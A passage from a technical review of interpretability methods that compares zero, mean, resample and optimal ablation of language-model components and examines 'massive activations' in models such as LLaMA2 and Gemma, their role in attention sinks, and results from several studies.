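Agreement between magnitude and the effect of zero ablation is weak evidence that size indicates importance, because zero ablation displaces a component by its magnitude. Checking a magnitude ranking this way compares magnitude with magnitude times sensitivity, so the two will tend to agree even if sensitivity is unrelated to size. Agreement under mean or resample ablation is more informative, because those baselines remove the advantage of a large mean.

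When the mean is close to zero, |m|² + V is close to V, so the choice between zero and mean ablation matters less. This fits a result in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), where the two methods agreed almost perfectly in models with near-zero mean activations but much less well in GPT-2, whose means are often not near zero.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, derive a version of this result that accounts for sensitivity. They split a component's output into a constant and a part that varies between prompts, and multiply each by the gradient of the model's output. Let N be the mean squared effect of the constant and C that of the varying part. Up to error terms that they bound, zeroing the component changes the model's output by C + N in mean square, and swapping in the component's value from a similar prompt changes it by 2C. Swapping therefore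 has a larger effect than zeroing when C is greater than N, and they call such a component a content channel. When N is greater, they call it a deletion-sensitive substrate.

A would be a substrate and B a content channel. Under the linear approximation, the ratio of 2C to C + N can be at most 2. For the first MLP of GPT-2 small on factual questions, Guo, Du and Chen measured a ratio of 2.31. Sampling error could explain the excess, or the wrong content may have done more harm than expected from its displacement alone.

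### Which mean, and over what

In these formulas, m and V depend on the inputs and positions over which the experimenter averages, as well as on the component. Suppose a coordinate equals 2,500 at the first of 1,000 positions and zero at the rest, on every input. Its average over all positions is 2.5. Mean ablation with this average replaces 2,500 with 2.5 at the first position, a displacement 99.9 per cent as large as under zero ablation. If the experimenter instead computes a separate mean for each position, each mean equals the original value and ablation changes nothing.

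Pooling the positions makes a fixed value count as variance. The pooled mean square is 6,250, of which |m|² supplies 6.25 and V the remaining 6,243.75. Treating the first position separately makes V zero and puts the whole value in the mean. Two researchers could therefore both report "mean ablation" of this coordinate, and the one who pooled positions could find serious damage while the other found none.

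Resampling has the same ambiguity. A value from the same position in another input is again 2,500, so nothing changes. If the replacement can come from any position, it is nearly always zero, but about one draw in a thousand is 2,500. Unlike mean ablation, resampling across positions can therefore put 2,500 at a position where the model never has such a value.

Papers differ in whether they pool ablation means across token positions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools its means over all token positions of 96 prompts, and draws each resampled value from a random prompt and position. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compute a separate mean for each position from 20,000 samples. When prompts differ in length, they use one shared mean for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Otherwise, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt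 would be that prompt's own value, which would identify the prompt instead of hiding it.

Li and Janson also exclude the first position when they zero-ablate single heads and MLPs. It holds the same padding token for every input, which they regard as part of the architecture. Excluding it is sensible if the aim is to remove information about the input. But the extreme values that Sun and colleagues studied occur mostly at the first token, so a zero ablation that excludes this position can't show whether the model depends on those values.

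The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of positions. If the answer to every prompt in the reference set is a person's name, a component that signals "the answer is a name" has nearly the same value across the set, so mean ablation preserves the signal. An average over general text would remove much of it. Li and Janson describe a variant that averages over counterfactual prompts, which keep the form of the task but change the relevant details. Guo, Du and Chen instead swap between similar prompts. For each prompt, they pick a donor from the ten most similar, measuring similarity by the model's preference for the right answer and by how strongly each layer contributes to the output.

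### Objections to each baseline

Critics of zero ablation usually object that the model may never produce a zero. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation. *AtP* defines a component's contribution using only pairs of real prompts, which excludes zero and mean ablation because the values they insert may not occur on any real prompt. If the ablated component is large, some of the damage may also come from normalisation leaving the other components at an unfamiliar scale, as in the worked example.

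How unrealistic a value zero is depends on the component and on how the model was trained. An SAE feature is inactive at most tokens, so zero is its most common value. Suppose a feature has activation 50 at 1 per cent of tokens and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. Zeroing it changes only the tokens where it was active, while mean ablation also switches it on slightly at the other 99 per cent, so the mean is the less realistic replacement here. Li and Janson observe that a model trained with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero, learns to treat zero as missing information. Dropout also encourages the model to spread the same computation over several components, which makes any one of them look less important.

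Li and Subramani (2026) use zero ablation with a control in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They ablate a set of components that they expect to matter for a task, then a random set with the same number of each type, and count only the difference in accuracy between the two. This accounts for the general harm of deleting parts of a network. But the control doesn't match the sets by magnitude. If the chosen components have larger activations than the random ones, the difference still includes the effect of zeroing, which moves larger activations further.

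Mean ablation stays closer to the model's normal values, but the mean may not resemble any of them. Suppose a component is 10 for singular nouns and −10 for plural nouns. Its mean is 0, which represents neither, and later layers may not process that value sensibly. The mean of vectors that point in different directions is also shorter than those vectors are on average, so mean ablation of a component that makes up much of the stream can disturb the scale as zero ablation does. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if the output depends linearly on the component and the error is squared, but they warn that it can be arbitrarily bad when later computation is strongly nonlinear.

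Resampling inserts values that the model really produces, but on a different input. Li and Janson distinguish the harm of losing information (deletion) from the harm of inserting false information (spoofing). For example, a classifier might have two possible inputs and one component that alone determines the label. If that component's information is removed, the best the model can do is give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The losses differ only because of the replacement, since the component is equally important in both cases.

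In an example from Guo, Du and Chen, GPT-2 small continues "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP's output at the last position with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from rank 1 to rank 95. This shows that the later layers use this MLP's output, but it doesn't measure how well the model would do without that output.

A spoofed value can also conflict with the rest of the stream, because some components then indicate one input and some another. One could raise this objection to any intervention, since Li and Janson point out that a network's internal values nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination the model has never produced. They suggest asking instead whether later layers treat the replacement as false information. An unusual replacement does no harm if later layers respond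 to it as they would to the original, but even an ordinary value can do a lot of harm if it belongs to the wrong input.

Ablation methods disagree more when more components are replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass*, removing a set of important components gave results within seven points of each other under zero, mean and resampling ablation. Keeping only that set and replacing everything else preserved predictions in 33 per cent of cases under zero ablation and 3 per cent under resampling.

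Patching with closely matched prompts reduces conflict because most of the information in the inserted value is still correct. For the same reason, it removes only part of what the component carries. The prompt pairs also have to be constructed, and some behaviours may have no suitable contrasting prompt. An older method needs no contrasting prompt and instead adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda found evidence that this disrupts the model's mechanisms. In indirect object identification, one early head of GPT-2 small normally signals that a name has occurred twice, which helps the model choose the other name. Under Gaussian noise, the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and it scored as harmful on all three of their measures, though less strongly on logit difference. They did not see this when they swapped one name for another instead.

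### The argument for optimal ablation

Li and Janson begin with a different question: how well could the model have done on a task without this component? They require the replacement to be independent of the input, so that it can't give anything away, and then choose the one that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss between the two, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The expectation is over the task's inputs. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed.

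Li and Janson prove that no input-independent replacement has a lower expected loss than optimal ablation's constant, a*. If a method draws its replacement at random without regard to the current input, as resampling does, its expected loss is an average over the constants it might draw, which can't be lower than the expected loss of the best constant. Zero and mean ablation are the special case in which the method always draws the same constant. If one of these methods does more damage than a*, the excess can't come from deleting information about the input, because a* deletes just as much. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing, which made up most of the damage under the standard baselines in their measurements.

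By the formula above, the expected squared displacement under optimal ablation is |m − a*|² + V, which is never smaller than under mean ablation. Optimal ablation can move a component further and still do less harm, if later layers treat the new value as uninformative. For components A and B, with a linear output and squared error, a* is the mean, so B again ranks first.

The guarantee only covers comparisons between constants with the same scope. A single constant shared by all positions could do worse than a separate mean for each. Li and Janson use a single constant when they search for circuits, which are small sets of connections that can perform a task on their own, and they describe this choice as conservative.

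Optimal ablation has other limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If every possible value of a component strongly indicates some particular input, there is no neutral value, so even the best constant inserts false information and the measured loss is still too high. Optimal ablation could also make a component look less important than it is, because a constant fitted to keep the loss low may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since idle mechanisms would waste capacity. But Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when the usual heads fail, so networks do contain some spare mechanisms that an optimised constant could activate.

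Optimal ablation removes information about the input, and an activation that never varies contains none, however large it is. If a coordinate is 1,000 on every input, replacing it with the constant 1,000 leaves the model's output unchanged. Optimal ablation would therefore give the coordinate no importance, even if the model would fail with it set to zero.

### Reading two baselines together

Zero ablation also removes a component's average, so running it alongside mean or resample ablation is more informative than running either alone. "Damage" in the table below means clearly worse performance than ablating similar components at random. Mean and resample ablation share a column because both keep the component's average. If only resampling does damage, spoofing is a likely reason.

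The oddest combination is damage under mean ablation but none under zero ablation. In the linear approximation, if sensitivity is unrelated to the component's value, mean ablation changes the output by C in mean square and zero ablation changes it by C + N, so zeroing should never have the smaller effect. This combination suggests a nonlinear response. All four interpretations apply only to the inputs, positions and output measure used in the experiment.

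| Zero ablation | Mean or resample ablation | Most direct reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Damage | The model needs the way the value varies, and may also need its average | Both replacements are unrealistic or conflict with the rest of the stream |
| Damage | No damage | The model needs the value's usual level but not its variation, as with component A | Zeroing disturbs the normalisation; the reference inputs are too alike for the relevant variation to appear |
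| No damage | Damage | The model can do without the value but responds badly to a wrong one | Zero is the component's normal inactive state and the mean is not; later layers compensate for its absence but not for false information |
| No damage | No damage | The model does not need the component for this output | A backup takes over; the displacement stays within a stable region; gains on some inputs cancel losses on others |

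## Massive activations: setting them to zero versus setting them to their mean

The largest values in the residual stream are the best-studied case in which zero ablation does severe damage and mean ablation does almost none. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and tried both interventions on them in two LLaMA2 models. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison in more than a dozen models. Setting the values to their means remained harmless in almost all of them, but the effect of setting them to zero ranged from nothing to total collapse.

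### Where massive activations sit

A massive activation is a value at a single coordinate of a single token whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value across coordinates and tokens at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded top values of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2. Each token has 4,096 coordinates in this model, so a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive.

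In this model, massive activations always occupy coordinates 1415 and 2533, and they occur only at the first token of the input and at the first full stop or newline. An input with no full stop or newline has just two massive activations, both at the first token. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

The coordinates are fixed in other models too, but the tokens vary. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of", with values up to 7,100. (Outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens, are a separate phenomenon, and in the two LLaMA2 models they occupy different coordinates.)

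Almost any token produces a massive activation when it comes first, so the activation there carries almost no information about which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the items produced one. The trigger seems very simple. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace it to one coordinate in the input to a particular feed-forward block. When that coordinate rises above a threshold (or falls below one, depending on the model), the block's output contains massive activations.

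### The experiment on LLaMA2

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran each model normally up to the layer where massive activations first appear, which is layer 2 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 4 in the 13-billion one. At that layer only, they replaced the massive activations with either zero or their average over 100 sequences of ordinary text, then ran the remaining layers as usual. They measured accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks, and perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on three collections of text. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

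| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40 per cent on these tasks, so zeroing at most four activations in LLaMA2-7B left it with no measurable ability on them. The infinite perplexity probably reflects the limits of the number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 8,115 for a repeat of the intervention on the same model.

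As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of values close to the median in size, and performance did not drop. Zeroing a few values therefore doesn't always break the model. But the control doesn't show that the model is more sensitive to massive activations per unit of change, because it moved each value by only about 0.2. If the loss rose in proportion to the distance moved, at the average rate implied by the collapse, zeroing four median-sized values would raise perplexity by about 0.005, too little to notice.

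### How far each replacement moves the value

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0 across 100 sequences. Setting it to zero therefore moves it by about 2,557, roughly 18 times the 141 that setting it to its mean typically does. The ratio was almost the same for the second largest, at −1,507.0 ± 83.0. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest was −1,277.5 ± 14.6, and the ratio was about 87.

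Mean ablation moves the value much less than zeroing does, but the shift of 141 is still about 700 times the median magnitude and above the threshold of 100 for a massive activation. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity did not rise above its original 5.47 in the experiment. If loss rose in proportion to displacement, the shifts of 141 and 83 in the two coordinates would have raised it to about 8.

Normalisation probably explains this. Each of the two coordinates has a standard deviation of 5.5 per cent of its mean, as one would expect if they rise and fall together. Equal percentages don't prove this, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that massive activations at a token keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. If both coordinates grow by 5 per cent, the token's vector gets longer but hardly changes direction, so the normalised copy that the next block receives stays nearly the same. Mean ablation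 therefore mostly removes variation that normalisation would have removed anyway.

Zeroing both coordinates removes nearly all of the length of the token's residual vector, so its direction changes almost completely, as in the earlier worked example. Later blocks then receive a vector unlike any they normally receive at that position.

Neither Sun, Chen and colleagues nor Owen and colleagues tried resample ablation, but much of its effect at the first token is predictable. The first token can attend only to itself, so later tokens can't affect its residual stream. Many models start every input with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The massive activation there is then identical on every prompt, so replacing it with the value from the same position in another prompt changes nothing. Without the BOS token, resampling would typically change LLaMA2-7B's largest value by √2 × 141, or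 about 199. Most of that change should again lie along the vector, so little damage seems likely. The argument doesn't cover massive activations at full stops or other later tokens, which can depend on the preceding text.

### Results in other models

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their language-model interventions only on LLaMA2, and without the BOS token. Owen and colleagues tested 18 models with and without the token. With the token present, they found massive activations in every model except OLMo-2-7B. As in the original experiment, they intervened once, at the layer where the massive activations first appeared. They computed separate means for the first position and for later positions because the values at each differ greatly in size.

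The table shows results on WikiText with the BOS token. The last column converts the change in perplexity into a change in average loss per token, in natural-log units.

| Model | Normal perplexity | Set to zero | Set to mean | Rise in loss from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | 7.8 |
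| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 9.79 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 | less than 0.01 |

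Setting massive activations to zero multiplied WikiText perplexity by at least ten in nine of the 17 models that have them, and raised it by at most 11 per cent in the other eight.

The perplexities for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B are too high to be explained by lost information alone. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is a few hundred thousand at most. These models did far worse, so zeroing must have made them assign high probability to wrong tokens. In Li and Janson's terms, much of the damage came from inserting false information.

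The mean-ablation column is weaker evidence than it appears. When every prompt starts with a BOS token, the first-position value is always the same, so replacing it with its mean cannot change the output. Only the massive activations at later tokens test the hypothesis.

The runs without the BOS token are more informative, because the first token then varies. Mean ablation still did little harm in most models. Perplexity stayed at 5.12 in LLaMA2-7B and went from 5.00 to 4.98 in Mistral-7B. The clearest exceptions were two Gemma 3 models, where the exact activation values seem to matter a little. In Gemma-3-4B, perplexity rose from 8.47 to 9.00 under mean ablation and to 266.79 under zeroing. In Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 14.35 to 14.91 under mean ablation and to 15.87 under zeroing, so the increase from mean ablation was more than a third of the increase from zeroing.

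### Whether larger values do more damage

Owen and colleagues looked for a clear indicator of when setting massive activations to zero harms a model, and found none. If magnitude indicated importance, the models with the largest massive activations should degrade most.

Gemma 3 is a counterexample to the idea that larger activations matter more. Its activations exceed about 65,500, the largest number the common 16-bit format can hold and roughly 25 times the peak in LLaMA2-7B. Yet zeroing the massive activations barely affected the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions on WikiText. It raised the perplexity of the 4-billion version from 6.88 to 172.25, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference either. Sun, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier report of values up to 3,000 in GPT-2's second-to-last layer. That is more than twice the peak in LLaMA2-13B, which collapsed under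 zeroing while GPT-2 was almost unaffected.

These comparisons are rough, because the highest value in a network may be much larger than the value at the layer where the experimenter intervened. But training runs suggest the same conclusion. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, its largest activation grew from 3,818 to 12,275, while its perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4.

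Owen and colleagues noticed a weak relationship between the harm from zeroing and how massive activations change across layers. Zeroing tended to do the most harm in models such as LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations shoot up in the first few layers, stay flat and drop near the end. In Falcon-7B the rise and fall are a little more gradual, and the damage was moderate. In Falcon-2-11B the values increase in several steps through the middle layers, and the damage was slight. Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern, since its values spike in the last layer and zeroing was catastrophic.

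The pattern may partly reflect how the experiment works. Overwriting a value once, at the layer where it first appears, removes it permanently only if no later layer adds to it. In Falcon-2-11B, later layers keep adding to the massive activations, so a coordinate set to zero early on could be large again a few layers later. A small effect in such a model would then show that the model can do without the early contribution, but not what happens when the massive activation is absent throughout.

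Omitting the BOS token also removes massive activations from some models, but it changes too much else to be a fair test. Without the token, Gemma-2-9B has no massive activations, and its perplexity rises from 6.38 to 122.60. Setting the massive activations to zero while keeping the token raised perplexity only to 7.09. Most of the harm from omitting the token therefore probably has another cause, such as the model never having learned to start without it.

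### Repeated zeroing in newer models

In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a newer type of model that uses ordinary attention in only some layers. The other layers use a method that takes less compute and compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state. The researchers found massive activations in 12 public models of this type, including models from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H families, with peaks just before the ordinary attention layers.

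They tested removal in six smaller research models, with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Unlike the earlier studies, they intervened before every ordinary attention layer, setting the first token's four largest coordinates to zero each time. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent, but the loss varied widely by task. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell by 5 per cent of its normal level, while accuracy on the hardest of three tests of finding a fact in a long text fell by 88 per cent.

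The largest coordinate was not always the critical one. In one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models, average accuracy was 62.5 per cent normally and 62.6 per cent after zeroing only the largest coordinate at each of these layers, but it fell to 25.9 per cent after zeroing the largest four. In another, accuracy fell from 63.6 per cent to 44.7 per cent with two coordinates zeroed, but only to 49.6 per cent with four. Zeroing more of a token's largest values doesn't always do more damage.

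Su and colleagues also tried replacing the activations with a mean in two of the models, and this time it was harmful. Perplexity rose from 14.61 to 19.96 in the smaller model and from 9.50 to 14.88 in the larger. Zeroing raised it to 51.97 and 14.73, respectively, so the mean was slightly worse than zero in the larger model.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the studies computed different means. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged massive activations over different inputs, as did Owen and colleagues. That mean is itself massive, so substituting it keeps the massive activation in place. Su and colleagues averaged the coordinate over all the tokens of the current prompt, which gives a value far below the first token's, so substituting it removes the massive activation.

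Some of the damage from zeroing could come from normalisation, which then enlarges the remaining coordinates. To check this in the same two models, Su and colleagues zeroed the four largest coordinates but kept the normalisation divisor from before the deletion. In the smaller model, average accuracy on four retrieval tasks was 28.9 per cent normally, 4.5 with ordinary zeroing and 15.2 with the fixed divisor. In the larger model, the corresponding figures were 47.1, 28.9 and 22.3. Rescaling therefore accounted for some of the damage in the smaller model and none in the larger, so most of the loss in both must have another source.

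Zeroing four randomly chosen coordinates had almost no effect, but their values were far smaller than the massive activations, as with the median-sized control in LLaMA2. Su and colleagues looked for four other coordinates at the same token whose removal would move the vector equally far, to within 5 per cent. They found none in 4,096 attempts per model. Typically, the four largest alternatives together had only 7 per cent of the required length in one model and 17 per cent in the other. A control of equal size may be impossible with these models' natural values, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of removing the massive activations in particular from the effect of moving the vector so far.

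*Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that, in models that process images as well as text, suppressing massive activations at image tokens left behaviour nearly unchanged in eight of the ten models that had them, but substantially changed free-form answers in the other two. So recent models still differ in whether they depend on these activations.

### A constant that the model needs

LLaMA2 stops working when its massive activations are set to zero, but it still works when they are fixed at their mean. They are therefore extremely important to the model, even though they carry almost no information about the input.

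Setting a component to zero can do great damage even when setting it to its mean does little, if the component has a large average and varies little, like component A in the earlier comparison of baselines. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as biases, like the constant b in the linear formula y = wx + b. Deleting b ruins the predictions, even though b is the same for every input x and so carries no information about it. The main known function of massive activations is to turn certain tokens into attention sinks. In the terms of Guo, Du and Chen, they are an extreme deletion-sensitive substrate, since nearly all of their effect comes from their constant part.

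Whether setting massive activations to zero or to their mean is the more relevant test depends on the purpose. Someone who compresses a model by storing its activations with less precision has to preserve massive activations, at least in models like LLaMA2-7B. But these activations would be nearly the same whether the model answered "Paris" or "Rome", so someone who wants to know why it gave one answer and not the other can mostly ignore them, even though they still rank first by magnitude.

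Vision models provide a stronger test of the claim that such values carry no information about the input. Some of them have extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the largest version of one such model, DINOv2-reg, massive activations occur in only one register. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the entire vector of every register with its average over 10,000 images, at every layer. Accuracy in that version stayed at 87.0 per cent, and in three smaller versions it changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. So a token's entire vector, and not just its largest coordinates, can be replaced by a constant with little effect on accuracy.

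In language models, mean ablation does not test whether the positions of massive activations carry information. In LLaMA2-7B, the second pair of these activations appears at the first full stop or newline, so its position depends on the text. Both Sun, Chen and colleagues and Owen and colleagues replaced the values where they occurred, which preserved their positions. The exact value at such a token carries little information, but later layers could still get information about the input from the presence of a massive activation there.

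Setting massive activations to their mean is harmless, which shows that the model tolerates a constant near the usual value, but a different constant might work better. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that tokens with massive activations have very similar vectors even on diverse inputs, and reports better performance on several tasks after an intervention that reduces this similarity. Su and colleagues kept the first token's large values from decaying between ordinary attention layers, and average retrieval accuracy over their six models rose from 35.3 to 37.1 per cent.

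## What massive activations do and whether models can be trained without them

Although its massive activations hardly vary, LLaMA2-7B depends on them, mainly because of its attention heads. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these activations from the block that writes them to the block that cancels them. They then trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models to test whether a transformer has to develop them.

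### The life cycle of a massive activation

LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, writes the massive activations. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the residual stream carries the massive activations forward almost unchanged. Block 62 then cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the massive activations and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

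A single feed-forward block can write such large values because of the way it combines its neurons. In Llama models it computes

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where x is the normalised vector, ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged. At the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU has very little effect. Each output coordinate is then roughly a sum of products of two linear functions of x, which makes it quadratic in x. In the coordinates that become massive, a single direction s dominates this quadratic function:

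output ≈ λ(s · x)² = λ d cos²θ

Here λ is a constant for each coordinate, d is the number of coordinates, and θ is the angle between x and s. The second form follows because normalisation gives x a length of √d. If d is 4,096, cos²θ averages 1/4,096 for a vector in a random direction, so the output is about λ, compared with 4,096λ for a vector exactly along s. The direction s is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, which explains why they become massive together and in almost fixed ratios.

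The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. The attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to it on every prompt, and this map turns almost any vector towards s. Full stops and newlines reach it similarly because early heads make them attend mostly to themselves. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* locates the jump in Qwen3-4B at layer 7 and finds that the learned gains of the preceding normalisation contribute to it by amplifying the first token much more than the others.

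### How massive activations create attention sinks

Because massive activations keep nearly fixed ratios, the tokens that have them end up with almost the same vector after normalisation, close to zero in all but a few coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the vectors of such tokens vary before block 4 but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to, then scores each key by its dot product with the query. The key is the token's normalised vector multiplied by a matrix. If only a few entries of the vector are nonzero, the key is a combination of a few rows of that matrix. In practice, these keys occupy just one or two dimensions and stay nearly the same on every prompt. A head can therefore learn queries that score highly against this nearly constant key whatever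 the text, which makes the token an attention sink.

This is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe attending to a sink as approximately doing nothing, since the head copies almost no information from that token. They found that the strength of the sinks in the middle layers of Pythia 410M varies with the prompt. So the amount of attention a sink token receives can depend on the text, even though the token is nearly constant.

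The mechanism depends more on the constant vector than on the large activation that produces it. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) uses this to run models at low numerical precision. Its method sets the tokens with massive activations to zero before matrix multiplication, then inserts precomputed vectors in later layers. The paper reports accuracy close to the original model's.

### Removing them from a trained model

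To test whether massive activations cause attention sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first-layer MLP adds to the residual stream at the beginning-of-sequence token in LLaMA3 8B, and let the rest of the model run normally. This token's norm is usually at least 100 times that of other tokens, but after the removal it stayed within a factor of two. The sink rate, which is the share of heads that on average give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention, fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1.

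Deleting the MLP's contribution also prevented what the paper calls compression. This was measured by putting the vectors of all tokens in a prompt into one matrix and calculating an entropy for how evenly the matrix's squared length is spread over different directions. The entropy is zero when a single direction accounts for all of the squared length. It normally falls to 0.02 bits, but after the deletion it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

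A massive activation necessarily lowers this entropy. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. Suppose the first token's vector has length 100 and 100 other tokens' vectors each have length 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 100, so one direction accounts for at least 99 per cent of the total, even if the other vectors point in unrelated directions. The measured compression therefore doesn't imply that the other tokens' vectors have lost information.

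The effect on attention is better evidence that massive activations do something, because it isn't true by definition. But the experiment is a zero ablation, and it removes the MLP's entire output at that token, not only the massive coordinates. Mean ablation would have changed nothing, because the token is fixed. The experiment shows that the sinks in LLaMA3 8B depend on a constant contribution from the MLP.

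Other models needed more extensive deletions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed MLP contributions at two layers of Qwen2 7B and four layers of Pythia 410M. Removing only one stage only partly reduced compression. They also report that in some models the sinks persisted after the compression was gone.

Several large coordinates can also support the same sink. In an early Pythia-410m checkpoint, McClendon and colleagues found that ablating any one of the three main coordinates reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, whereas ablating all three reduced it by 0.08. Ablating them one at a time would therefore understate their importance, because the other two can largely compensate for the missing one.

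### Massive activations and robustness

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different function, which is to make predictions harder to change with small perturbations. A simple neuron switches on or off when its input x crosses the boundary w · x + b = 0. The distance from x to that boundary is |w · x + b|/|w|. If one coordinate of x is very large and the neuron gives it enough weight, x lies far from the boundary, and a small perturbation can't switch the neuron.

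They tested this by zeroing the four or six largest activations in three small models: an image classifier (ViT Tiny), a GPT model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. Consistency in the table is the percentage of predictions that stay the same under an attack that searches for small, harmful changes to the input.

| Model | Measure | Normal | Largest zeroed | Random zeroed |
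|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | Accuracy | 71.88% | 59.38% | 71.72% |
| ViT Tiny | Consistency | 39.84% | 21.88% | 38.75% |
| GPT | Accuracy | 63.48% | 25.98% | 63.67% |
| GPT | Consistency | 59.38% | 1.95% | 57.30% |
| Pythia 160M | Accuracy | 41.21% | 21.09% | 40.55% |
| Pythia 160M | Consistency | 6.64% | 0.98% | 6.05% |

The random control has the same weakness as the one in LLaMA2, so the experiment can't separate the role of these activations from the effect of a large displacement. Accuracy fell along with consistency, and a damaged model may make less certain predictions, which are easier to flip. Fahradyan and colleagues did not try mean ablation, which would have been a good test of their account. If robustness comes from the size of a nearly constant activation, fixing that activation at its mean should preserve robustness.

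They acknowledge that their theory leaves out attention and normalisation. Normalisation limits every coordinate that reaches a neuron to at most √d, so further growth in the residual stream can't keep pushing the input away from the boundary. That growth could still help, because a perturbation of fixed length changes the direction of a token's vector less when the vector is longer.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to massive activations that occur at only a few tokens, because Fahradyan and colleagues found large values at every token in the GPT and Pythia models. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the large activations appeared in different coordinates for different digits, so they carried information about the input, unlike those in LLaMA2.

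### What a trained model depends on and what the task requires

All these interventions change a model whose weights training has already fitted to massive activations. They measure how much the model depends on them:

dependence = L(W, suppressed) − L(W, normal)

where L is the loss and W stands for the trained weights, which stay fixed. Whether the task requires massive activations is a question about the best weights for each condition:

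necessity = min L(W′, suppressed) − min L(W′, normal)

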